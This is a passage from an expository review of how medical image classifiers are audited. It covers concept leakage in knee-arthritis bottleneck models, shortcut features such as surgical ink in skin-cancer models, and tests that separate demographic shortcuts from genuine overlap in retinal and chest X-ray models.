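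The researchers then simulated a radiologist who corrects the model at test time. They replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate data, and recomputed the grade with *f*. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part, and most of the recorded values came from one reader. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but say that it would take studies with people to show this.

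Correcting the concept values did not always help. With λ set to 0.01, the joint model gave little weight to the concepts, and replacing its values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The model's values were labeled as clinical concepts, but *f* was not using them as measurements of those concepts.

The recorded concepts also have a weakness. The Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed signs other than narrowing only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zero for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs can therefore mean that nobody assessed them, while any higher value shows that a radiologist graded one of the patient's knees 2 or above at some visit. Some of the recorded concepts' power to predict the grade may come from this procedure rather than the condition of the knee.

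### How a concept value can carry other information

Leakage occurs when predicted concept values carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose two hospitals use different X-ray machines, and *g* gives a clear bone spur about 0.62 on images from hospital A and about 0.68 on images from hospital B. Both values are above 0.5, so the model correctly displays "bone spur: present" at both hospitals. Suppose also that the hospitals have equal numbers of patients with spurs, but 30% of those patients have severe arthritis at A and 70% at B.

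Someone who knows only that a spur is present can guess whether the arthritis is severe with at most 50% accuracy. But *f* receives the numbers themselves, so it can learn to predict severe arthritis above 0.65 and milder disease below it, which is right 70% of the time. Those predictions use the hospital as evidence, which medical norms forbid, while the screen shows a bone spur as the explanation.

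Leakage also makes corrections unpredictable. A radiologist who looks at a patient from hospital A and confirms the spur would replace 0.62 with 1. The model had already predicted the spur, but 1 is above 0.65, so the prediction changes from milder to severe.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two forms of leakage using mutual information, *I*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage means a predicted concept carries more information about the answer than the true concept does, or *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*). Inter-concept leakage means a predicted concept carries more information about a second concept than the first concept's true values do. In the hospital example, every patient has a spur, so the true concept gives no information about severity and *I*(*c*; *y*) = 0. The predicted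 value reduces uncertainty about severity from 1 bit to about 0.88, so *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) is about 0.12 bits. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that a leaky value can no longer be interpreted as the probability that the concept is present. In the example, 0.68 is no stronger evidence of a spur than 0.62.

### Experiments that found leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the same knee data. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared each with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for that concept. A single concept gives little information about the grade, so a model with a real bottleneck should have performed about as poorly as that predictor.

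| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' recorded values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. With one particular sign as its only concept, its error was 0.44, about the same as the ordinary network's, while the true value of that sign gave an error of 0.80. The number labelled as that sign therefore contained most of what the network had learned about the grade. The independent and sequential models stayed close to the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training rewards the model for encoding extra information in its concepts.

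Concept predictions can also carry extra information about the label without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a sequential model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The model's probability that a digit is a four depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so different digits receive different low probabilities, and *f* can learn which of these go with odd numbers. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) also describes high accuracy from uninformative concepts.

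Leakage was worse when the list of concepts was incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues made artificial data in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present. The true values of two concepts settle the answer half the time and otherwise leave even odds, so a predictor given only those two can reach 75% accuracy. A joint model with only those two concepts exceeded 90%, because its concept values also carried information about the third. The measured importance of the named concepts was also distorted. If the same happened in a knee model, an auditor who edited "bone spur" would be measuring the model's reliance on both spurs and any other information in that value. The researchers tried adding an unnamed unit to absorb the missing concept, but it did not do so consistently.

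*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't reduce accuracy. The paper gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps predict "male".

Tests for leakage can also miss it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true concepts, with a minimum of zero. The full knee model would score zero, because its error of 0.42 is much higher than the 0.16 possible with the true concepts. But the same training method leaked heavily when Margeloiu and colleagues kept only one concept.

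*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a stricter test for leakage, which involves retraining a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so a model that depends on their meaning should perform at chance. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage, while an older design that does not use human concept labels leaked strongly.

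A model can also have a low leakage score when its concepts do not explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Whether the concept is in the image

Leakage tests compare numbers with labels. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) proposes two metrics that check more directly whether the signs used in a model's explanation are in the image and whether the model found them in the right place. The existence metric counts how many of the concepts that contributed most to a prediction are present according to human labels. The location metric makes a heatmap for each of these concepts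 and checks whether its strongest region contains the centre of the relevant body part.

They applied the metrics to photographs of 200 bird species, using a kind of bottleneck that takes fewer resources to build and derives its concepts from concept activation vectors in an already trained network. The most important concept was present in only 49% of test images, and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". When the strongest region covered a twelfth of the image, it contained the right body part 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for a region chosen at random. When it covered half the image, it contained the right part 59% of the time.

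These results do not apply directly to the knee model, which was trained on a radiologist's values for each X-ray. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett expect models trained on labels for each image to do better. The existence metric also penalises reasoning from absence, which is often sound in medicine. For example, the lack of bone spurs is a good reason for a low grade.

But training on labels does not ensure that a model bases each concept on the right part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for standard bottleneck models trained on the bird photographs and found that the concept "wing pattern" drew on the whole bird, even with independent training. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study that covered the part of the image containing a concept and found that the models still predicted values for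 it. A knee model might similarly infer a spur from the narrowing that often accompanies it. Its concept accuracy would be high, but it would fail on a patient who has one sign without the other.

### Rounding and separate training

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to *f*. In the hospital example, 0.62 and 0.68 both become 1, which removes the information about the hospital. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way to restrict information. It also loses clinical detail, because the knee signs vary in severity. Rounding to the nearest degree of severity would keep more of what radiologists use.

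Rounding does not remove all leakage. If *g* tends to round doubtful spurs up at hospital B and down at hospital A, the yes-or-no values still carry information about the hospital. An auditor could at least detect this by comparing the error rates for spurs at the two hospitals.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each made by a random cut through the pixel values of digit images. With 100 such concepts, a model told odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% when it received unrounded values. The 78% is not leakage under the mutual-information definition, because the random labels carry that information, but it shows that a model can be fairly accurate with meaningless yes-or-no concepts.

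Independent training prevents *f* from learning to exploit a leak. Because *f* learns from the radiologists' values, it cannot learn that 0.65 separates the hospitals. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that provides the intended benefits of bottleneck models. On the knee data, it reduced accuracy only slightly. However, it does not affect how *g* recognises a spur.

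### Definitions that a doctor can edit

Another remedy replaces *g* with something a doctor can read. In Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022), *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, a concept is a list of entries in a patient's record, and it is present if at least one entry applies. "Fitness", for example, requires a high exercise capacity or a peak systolic blood pressure above 200. A doctor starts each list with one entry. The program then proposes others, favouring those that would improve the explanation and resemble entries the doctor has already accepted. The doctor accepts or rejects each one.

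Elshawi and Al-Mallah tested a program that uses clinical concepts to explain a model's predictions. Their data covered 34,212 people who had taken treadmill tests at hospitals around Detroit, 11.5% of whom died within ten years. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it classed patients as being at high or low risk of death. The program's concepts matched a clinician's definitions 98% of the time, compared with 85% for a method that learned concepts from labelled patients. Simple models built on the program's concepts reproduced the forest's answers in 87 to 88% of cases, compared with 77% for the other method.

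The feedback was simulated. The second author had written the full lists in advance, and the program accepted any proposal that appeared on them, so 98% measures how well the method recovered a known answer. The explanations also only approximate the forest near one patient at a time, and the forest itself never used the concepts. An earlier version of the method, in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, did predict from its concepts, but its accuracy on psychiatric records was 61%, compared with 67% for a random forest.

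Readable definitions make faults visible. A body mass index above 30 is on the lists for "obesity/diabetes", "dyslipidemia" (abnormal blood fats) and "cardiometabolic", so a heavy patient with normal blood fats counts as having dyslipidemia. Anyone who reads the list can see that this concept doesn't match its name and can remove the entry, whereas the same fault inside a neural network might never be found.

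The method needs inputs that already have names, so it cannot replace *g* in the knee model, because no list of pixels defines a bone spur. The nearest equivalent for images is to tie each concept to prototypes, which are typical examples that a doctor can compare with the patch the model found. Sinha and Zhang mention a 2024 design that uses prototypes at different layers of the network to connect concepts to the right parts of an image. Prototypes could expose a model that finds spurs in the wrong place. They do not stop leakage by themselves, since a similarity score of 0.62 or 0.68 can identify a hospital just as a probability can.

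### When a name is correct

All these remedies assume some standard for when a concept deserves its name. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a formal account of one. In it, a person has a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the world, such as the size of a bone spur. The person turns the knobs, watches the machine's values, and works out which value goes with which property. The person's word for a property applies to the machine's value if the person could use that value as they use the word.

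Alignment requires each named value to respond to only one property. As that property increases, the value must, on average, either always rise or always fall. In symbols, machine concept *M* is aligned with human concept *G* if *M* = μ(*G*, *N*), where *N* is independent noise and μ is on average monotonic in *G*.

The values in the hospital example fail the first condition, because moving the same knee from one hospital to the other changes "bone spur" from 0.62 to 0.68. The second condition rules out values such as 0.2 for no spur, 0.9 for a small one and 0.4 for a large one. These depend only on spurs, but a radiologist could not use them as a measure of spurs. Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage is zero if the named values carry no information about the properties they are supposed to exclude.

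The account explains why concept accuracy is too weak a test: it only compares concept values with labels on the images at hand. But the account is hard to apply because nobody can enlarge a spur in a real knee while leaving the joint space unchanged. An auditor could edit X-rays, or compare images of the same knee from two machines, which would test the hospital's effect directly. Marconato and colleagues also note that a model can be aligned with one person and not another, since a term such as "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

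Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the aim of removing all leakage. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate, and people will not want to use it. He argues that leakage is benign if the model still responds properly when its concepts are corrected, and that developers can encourage this by also training the model to answer well when all its concepts have their true values.

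The argument is weaker for knees than for most tasks. Predicting the grade from the ten recorded signs alone gave an error of 0.16, so the list is nearly sufficient and most of the model's error comes from misreading the X-ray. The argument is also more about accuracy and correction than about norms. A measure of how much information leaks does not distinguish information about a cyst missing from the list, which would be medically acceptable, from information about the hospital, which would not. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts threaten fairness but sees them as a problem of neural networks in general.

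### Relations between concepts

Even if every concept matches its name, a model may connect the concepts in ways no clinician would. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes that designers specify in advance which concepts may influence one another and which may influence the answer, and reports that this reduces leakage.

In their method, Abstraction Alignment, Boggust and colleagues represent human knowledge as a graph that links each concept to a more general one, such as "cardiologist" to "doctor", and measure how well a model's concepts agree with this graph. In a graph for knees, "spur on the femur" and "spur on the tibia" would both be linked to "bone spur". A model that confuses the two is making a mistake that a radiologist would understand. If it confuses a spur with a metal marker, the two share only a category as general as "bright area on an X-ray", which suggests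 that the model has not learned what a spur is.

Their medical example used the World Health Organization's disease hierarchy as the graph, and both the hierarchy and the hospital records had faults. A mismatch between a model and the graph may therefore come from the model, its training data or the graph, and finding out which requires someone with medical knowledge. Agreement between the two can also mislead. If the values for femur and tibia spurs both carried information about the hospital, they would rise and fall together, and the model would appear to have learned that the spurs are related.

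## Skin cancer classification and the search for unexpected concepts

The retinopathy and knee studies tested models against lists of signs that doctors had already written down. Such lists cannot reveal that a model relies on something nobody thought to include, and photographs of skin contain many such things. For example, dermatologists often mark a lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, so ink in a photograph suggests that a doctor was already worried. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that ink raised a certified network's melanoma scores and reduced its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. At those rates, 1,000 harmless lesions would produce 542 false alarms instead of 159.

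### Signs and distractions

Dermatologists look for melanoma with a dermatoscope, which magnifies a lesion and shows deeper layers of the skin. One standard, the 7-point checklist, covers pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), blue-whitish veil, blood vessels, streaks, blotches of pigment, dots and globules, and regression (areas where the lesion has faded). An atypical network or vessel pattern is a major criterion, and irregular blotches are a minor one.

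Other features of the photographs do not belong on the checklist. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), mention ruler marks and dark corners in images taken through a dermatoscope, and skin markings and clothing in ordinary photographs. Lighting and colour balance also vary between cameras. Skin tone is a harder case because a dermatologist has to allow for it when judging the colour of a lesion, even though dark skin is not itself a sign of cancer.

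### How Visual Concept Ranking works

Janizek and colleagues proposed a much wider search in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. They test a model against thousands of words to find out which ones matter to its answer. The models they audit take images and text as input and produce text, so the prompt asks whether a lesion is benign or malignant. The method has four steps:

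1. A separate vision-language model, trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well each word fits each image. The words are the 20,000 most common in English plus a list of dermatological terms.
2. For each word, a linear regression predicts these scores from the activations of the model under audit. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, give the word's concept activation vector *v*.
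3. The word's sensitivity is the average, over all *N* images, of the rate at which the log-probability *S* of "malignant" changes along that direction: ψ = (1/*N*) Σ ∇*S*(*aᵢ*) · *v*, where *aᵢ* are the activations for image *i*.
4. The auditor repeats the procedure on resampled sets of the images and uses a t-test to compare the average sensitivity with zero. A word passes only if p is below 0.05 divided by the number of words.

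With 20,000 words, the threshold in the last step is 0.0000025. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 1,000 words would pass by chance even if none had any effect. Unlike the TCAV score used for retinopathy, ψ accounts for the size of each derivative and doesn't require anyone to collect examples of each concept by hand. A run took 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card, and going from 500 words to 20,000 added only eight seconds.

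Every repetition draws on the same images, as in TCAV's significance test, so a chance pattern in those images can pass even this strict threshold. A word that passes still needs to be tested on new images.

### Synthetic pictures with known answers

Janizek and colleagues checked their scores on artificial pictures using eight pairs of features, such as red and green, square and circle, or left and right. For each pair, they trained OpenFlamingo-4B, an openly available model, to label pictures "positive" or "negative", and varied how strongly each feature was associated with the positive label. Testing each of the 16 features at five strengths, with ten repetitions, gave 800 conditions.

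The researchers measured a feature's true effect on test pictures that contained every combination of the two features equally often. The effect was the average probability of "positive" when the feature was present minus the average when it was absent. The correlation between the scores and the true effects was 0.53, so the scores explained about 28% of the variation. The correlation was above 0.6 for six pairs, but they found no significant positive correlation for left and right or for top and bottom. Heatmaps work better for these concepts because they show location directly.

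Finding the right words for concepts was difficult even with such simple pictures. For hollow and filled shapes, the expected words did not reach significance, so the researchers took "loops" and "spots" from the top of the ranking instead. For striped and solid rectangles, they used "bars" and "cube". They could choose sensible substitutes because they had drawn the pictures, an advantage an auditor of a medical model lacks.

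### When the audit images differ from the training images

In these first tests, a simpler method that correlates each word's scores with the model's output, without using the activations, tended to do slightly better. Janizek and colleagues compare this simpler method to MA-MONET, an earlier audit method that uses a vision-language model trained on dermatology images and text to find concepts associated with a model's outputs or errors.

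The simpler, correlational method failed when the audit pictures differed from the training pictures. In training, one feature always accompanied the positive label. A second, spurious feature appeared in 10% of positive pictures and 90% of negative ones, so the model should have learned to count it against "positive". In the audit pictures, it appeared in 80% of positive pictures and 20% of negative ones. Across 60 conditions, Visual Concept Ranking gave the spurious feature the correct negative sign 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the correlational method.

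The paper illustrates the gap with the example of a hospital marker. A chest X-ray model might detect pneumonia from cloudy areas in the lungs and not use the marker that a hospital places in the corner of its films. If an auditor tests the model on films from a hospital where the marker and pneumonia usually occur together, its output will be higher on marked films because those patients usually have cloudy lungs, and a correlational method will report the marker as important. Visual Concept Ranking instead measures how the output changes when the activations move along the marker's direction. If the model does not use the marker, the output should stay the same.

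How well this works depends on how well the regression separates the marker from the cloudy areas. Suppose that in the earlier toy model, *a* represents the cloudy areas and *b* the marker, and their correlation is 0.6. A regression that predicts the marker from both activations puts all its weight on *b*. The derivative is then 0, which is correct, whereas subtracting group averages gave 0.51. But if *b* also contains random noise with a variance of 0.25, the regression puts some weight on *a* and the derivative becomes 0.23. Because the significance test compares the result with zero, the marker would test as significant even though the model ignores it.

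### Ink, skin tone and body site

The search on skin photographs started from a puzzling result. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, to judge photographs of biopsied lesions. There were 208 photographs of light skin and 207 of dark skin, with almost the same share of cancers in each group. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o showed little bias between the groups. Adding example cases with the correct answers improved its performance on dark skin and worsened it on light skin, whether the examples showed dark skin, light skin or both. With balanced examples, the model also predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often on dark skin. The test set had only 104 photographs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

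Visual Concept Ranking needs a model's activations and gradients, which commercial providers do not release. Janizek and colleagues therefore looked for an open model with the same behaviour and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct. They ranked concepts separately for light and dark skin, with and without example cases. "Tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) significantly raised the probability of "malignant" in every setting except light skin with examples. But the photographs that best matched these words mostly showed blue and purple ink, so an auditor who trusted the word "purpura" could have mistaken a shortcut for a clinical sign.

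From the ranking, the researchers predicted that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" on dark skin with or without examples, but on light skin only without them. They generated pictures of skin without lesions, drew four purple dots on each, and found this pattern. This is good evidence that the model relies on purple dots, at least on bare skin, but it does not show that ink causes the accuracy gap. Ink may help the model identify cancers in this collection, in which case the model would become less accurate on light skin when it stops using ink there. Removing the ink from real photographs and measuring the gap again would test this. Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the examples of one skin type, but they did not check.

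In a larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, the words that most reduced the probability of "malignant" included "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The matching photographs showed faces, necks and scalps. The model also gave generated pictures of faces and scalps a lower probability of "malignant" than pictures of plain skin. Janizek and colleagues treat this as a shortcut that could lead to missed cancers. Body site is less clearly irrelevant than ink, because the site of a lesion can matter to a diagnosis. The generated pictures contained no lesions, so they show that the background affects the output, but they do not show whether the model would miss a melanoma on the scalp.

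### Dermatologists compare altered photographs

DeGrave and colleagues searched for unexpected concepts without a list of words. They audited five classifiers: two phone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic classifiers (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. For each classifier, they trained a generator to turn a photograph of a lesion into two altered versions, one that was classified as benign and one that was classified as malignant. Such pairs of images are counterfactual explanations.

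Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which and described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had compared 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a menu to speed up the work, but the dermatologists could still add new terms. The table lists some of the features they noted.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Standing in dermatology |
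|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Toward malignant, except in ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | A sign of melanoma |
| Atypical pigment network | Toward malignant in three classifiers on dermatoscope images | A sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil | Toward malignant in some, most clearly the competition classifier | A sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
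| Prominent skin grooves | Toward benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | May reflect body site or age |
| Pinker image | Toward benign in DeepDerm, toward malignant in Scanoma | None; probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Toward malignant in ordinary photographs | None; could be skin tone or lighting |

The results for pink images are the best supported, because colour was the one image feature the researchers could reliably change without changing others. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images, and the classifiers' scores moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The results for darker surrounding skin remain ambiguous because the generator could not separate skin tone from shadow, although the classifier with the strongest effect had been trained only on photographs of light skin.

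The dermatologists also judged which version of each lesion looked more like melanoma. Scanoma agreed with them most, but other classifiers were more accurate. This is further evidence that agreement with experts is a poor measure of whether a classifier works. How often a feature appears in the notes is also a poor measure of its strength, because that depends on how common the feature is in the images and how easily a dermatologist can see it.

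*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change in a generated image may reflect the generator's biases instead of the classifier's decision. DeGrave and colleagues reduced this risk by training the generator to make images look realistic in general, without pushing them to resemble typical images of either class. Experts who describe the images in their own words can still miss a pattern that they do not notice or have no word for. Visual Concept Ranking can also miss a pattern if no word in its vocabulary describes it.

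### From planted features to real ones

Planting a feature in the training data lets an auditor test a search for unexpected concepts against a known answer. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions in a training set. Their classifier adds up evidence from 144 learned concepts, which they group into six axes. The contributions of these axes, plus a fixed term for each diagnosis, sum exactly to the output. The classifier learned to rely on the dot, and its accuracy fell by 25.1 percentage points on test images where the dot appeared on other lesions instead of melanomas.

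One end of a single axis accounted for 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and a vision-language model labeled that end "a green dot". Removing the axis raised accuracy on those test images from 58.1% to 78.0%. The gain was smaller with a weaker link, from 75.3% to 80.5% when 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions had the dot. Real shortcuts may be subtler than either of these.

Finding a name was also easier than it would be in practice. The method picks names from a fixed list of terms, so it can name a green dot only if the list includes that term. To find real shortcuts, Huang and colleagues looked for axes that tracked known facts about how the images were made. In skin images, one axis separated surgically removed lesions from lesions that doctors had only monitored, but further tests indicated that the classifier did not rely on it. In chest X-rays, another axis tracked whether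 the film was taken from the front or the back. Films taken from the front often come from the bedsides of sicker patients, and this shortcut did affect predictions. This kind of search covers only what someone has recorded or thought to measure.

A green dot looks like nothing else on skin, but the signs of melanoma overlap and often occur together. Rahman and colleagues therefore used the clinical signs themselves as controls. They trained each classifier to detect one sign from the checklist, so an audit of that classifier should identify that sign. Their audit used an image generator that could adjust each sign separately, and they recorded how the classifier's output changed with each adjustment.

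A control for blue-whitish veil failed at first. Images with high and low veil scores differed more in blood vessels and pigment network than in veil, so the classifier had probably learned the wrong signs. TCAV passed this faulty control because its examples came from the same labels. The researchers then paired images that differed in one sign but were similar in the other six. They trained 16 classifiers on such pairs, and the dial audit identified the right sign for all 16, while TCAV did so for 11. Part of TCAV's poor result came from the layers they tested, where the derivative is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1.

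A regression of each classifier's output on measured signs also identified all 16 targets, but its results differed from the dial audit's on real melanoma classifiers. The regression ranked blood vessels highest in the six classifiers first tested, while the dials gave the largest average effect to pigmentation. Correlation between signs makes regression unreliable on ordinary photographs, and matching had removed most of that correlation. A method can therefore pass every test with known answers and still mislead an auditor about a real classifier. Failing such a test is a more reliable guide to how a method will perform on real classifiers, since a method that cannot tell left from right in simple drawings is unlikely to do so in photographs of skin.

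The dial audit did not isolate pigmentation either, because turning it up changed the veil more than twice as much as pigmentation itself on the researchers' measure. As a baseline, they also audited 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. Eleven of these responded most to pigmentation, so its top rank alone is weak evidence of what a classifier has learned. The size of the response was more informative, since pigmentation raised the output of all 15 melanoma classifiers trained on the main data set, and the average effect, adjusted for scale, was about four times that in the shuffled classifiers. Even with the matched controls, researchers know what a classifier was trained to detect but not how it does so, because one trained to detect pigment network may rely on something that accompanies it.

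## Age and sex in models that read retinal photographs and chest X-rays

A patient's age can be a medical reason for a diagnosis, unlike ink on the skin. Glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, becomes far more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing alter the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If a model detects glaucoma less accurately after an auditor removes age from its activations, the model may have been treating older-looking eyes as likelier to have glaucoma, or the disease may look partly like ageing, so that removing age also removed some signs of the disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the first case a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes a test to tell them apart.

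### Reading demographics from medical images

Researchers already knew that networks could predict age and sex from retinal photographs. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks could also recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The paper measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.95 to 0.99 on chest X-rays and 0.82 to 0.84 on mammograms. Body mass index alone gave at most 0.55, so differences in build did not explain the result. Radiologists cannot recognise race from these images, so they would not notice if a model used it to misclassify patients.

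Other studies found demographic information in many kinds of image. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports it in models for chest, eye and skin images, and *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) looks for it in tissue slides. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three experienced radiologists tried to identify sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. They did worse than a simple classifier that used the activations of a foundation model, a large network trained on many images for general use.

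Banerjee and colleagues also trained a probe to read race from the activations of a network that detects disease, and it reached an AUC of 0.86. They took this as a sign that the network had learned racial information while learning to detect disease, but *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) showed that race can also be read from networks that were never trained on X-rays. On one collection of chest X-rays, the AUCs for race were 0.78 to 0.80 with a disease network, 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 with an untrained network. The X-rays themselves contain information about race, and many networks preserve it whether or not their disease predictions depend on it.

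The amount of demographic information in a model is also a poor guide to whether it is fair. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, compared networks from which age could be predicted equally well, to within about nine years. The networks' error rates differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age when sick and healthy patients in the training data had similar ages, and by about 47% per decade when the sick patients were 11 years older on average.

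### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tests reliance by removing a concept from the activations. Let *x* be the activations for one image. Sharma finds a direction for age by subtracting group averages, as in the toy model, with the groups divided at age 60:

*d*(age) = mean(*x* | age ≥ 60) − mean(*x* | age < 60)

The direction for sex is the difference between the averages for the two sexes. After adjusting the two directions to have length 1 and to be at right angles, call them *u*₁ and *u*₂. Erasure subtracts the part of *x* that lies along each:

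*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *u*₁)*u*₁ − (*x* · *u*₂)*u*₂

A new disease classifier then learns from *x*′, and the loss is the fall in AUC on patients it has not seen:

*L* = AUC(classifier trained on *x*) − AUC(classifier trained on *x*′)

A loss of 0.05 means that the classifier correctly ranks five fewer of every 100 random pairs of a sick and a healthy patient.

Erasing the age direction from a model's activations can reduce accuracy by more than age contributed. In a hypothetical group of 100 older and 100 younger people, 30 of the older people and 10 of the younger have a disease. One activation measures a sign of the disease and averages 2 in sick people and 0 in healthy people, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Another activation is 1 for older people and −1 for younger ones. The best combination of the two has an AUC of 0.932, and the sign alone has 0.921, so age contributes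 about 0.01. Because more of the older people are sick, the average difference between the age groups includes some of the disease sign. Erasing that direction damages the sign and lowers the AUC to 0.904, a loss of 0.028, which is almost three times what age contributed. The loss may be smaller in a real model, where a classifier might recover the sign from hundreds of other activations.

### Matching patients before erasing

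Sharma's test removes the link between demographics and diagnosis by choosing which patients to compare. Matching has exposed shortcuts before. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, recount an earlier study in which a hip-fracture model's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when researchers matched patients on personal and hospital variables. Sharma combines matching with erasure:

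1. Pair each sick patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Use each patient only once.
2. Train a disease classifier on these pairs, erase age and sex, train it again and record the loss, *L*(matched).
3. Give each patient the age and sex of another patient chosen at random, build and erase the directions in the same way, and record the loss. Do this 20 times.
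4. Subtract the average loss with shuffled demographics from the loss with real ones: *E* = *L*(matched) − (1/20) Σ *L*(shuffled).
5. Repeat the procedure with 20 different random pairings, average *E*, and count how often it is positive.

Within the pairs, age and sex no longer help to predict the disease. If the original loss came only from the statistical link between these traits and the disease, the excess loss *E* should be about zero. If the disease itself changes the image in the same direction as ageing, erasing that direction should still remove some signs of the disease, so *E* should be positive. In the example above, the paired older and younger groups are equally likely to be sick, so the age direction no longer contains the disease sign and erasing it causes no loss.

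The shuffled demographics are needed because removing any two directions can reduce accuracy. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasing age and sex from matched patients reduced accuracy by 0.023. On its own, that drop would look like a large overlap, but erasing shuffled age and sex reduced accuracy by 0.024.

### Results in twelve settings

Sharma tested three models on each of four tasks. Two tasks were detecting glaucoma in retinal photographs, one using the ODIR-5K collection and the other using PAPILA. The other two were detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid around the lungs (effusion) on chest X-rays. A negative excess in the table means that erasing the real demographics reduced performance less than erasing shuffled ones.

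| Task | Models, in order | Loss on all patients | Excess after matching age | Excess after matching age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound, DINOv2, Dual-IFM | 0.022, 0.008, 0.021 | 0.008, −0.001, 0.003 | Within 0.001 of zero |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound, DINOv2, Dual-IFM | 0.057, 0.090, 0.032 | −0.017, −0.003, −0.010 | Not tested |
| Enlarged heart | RAD-DINO, DINOv2-B, DINOv2-L | 0.016, 0.026, 0.023 | 0.002, 0.006, 0.008 | Within 0.001 of zero |
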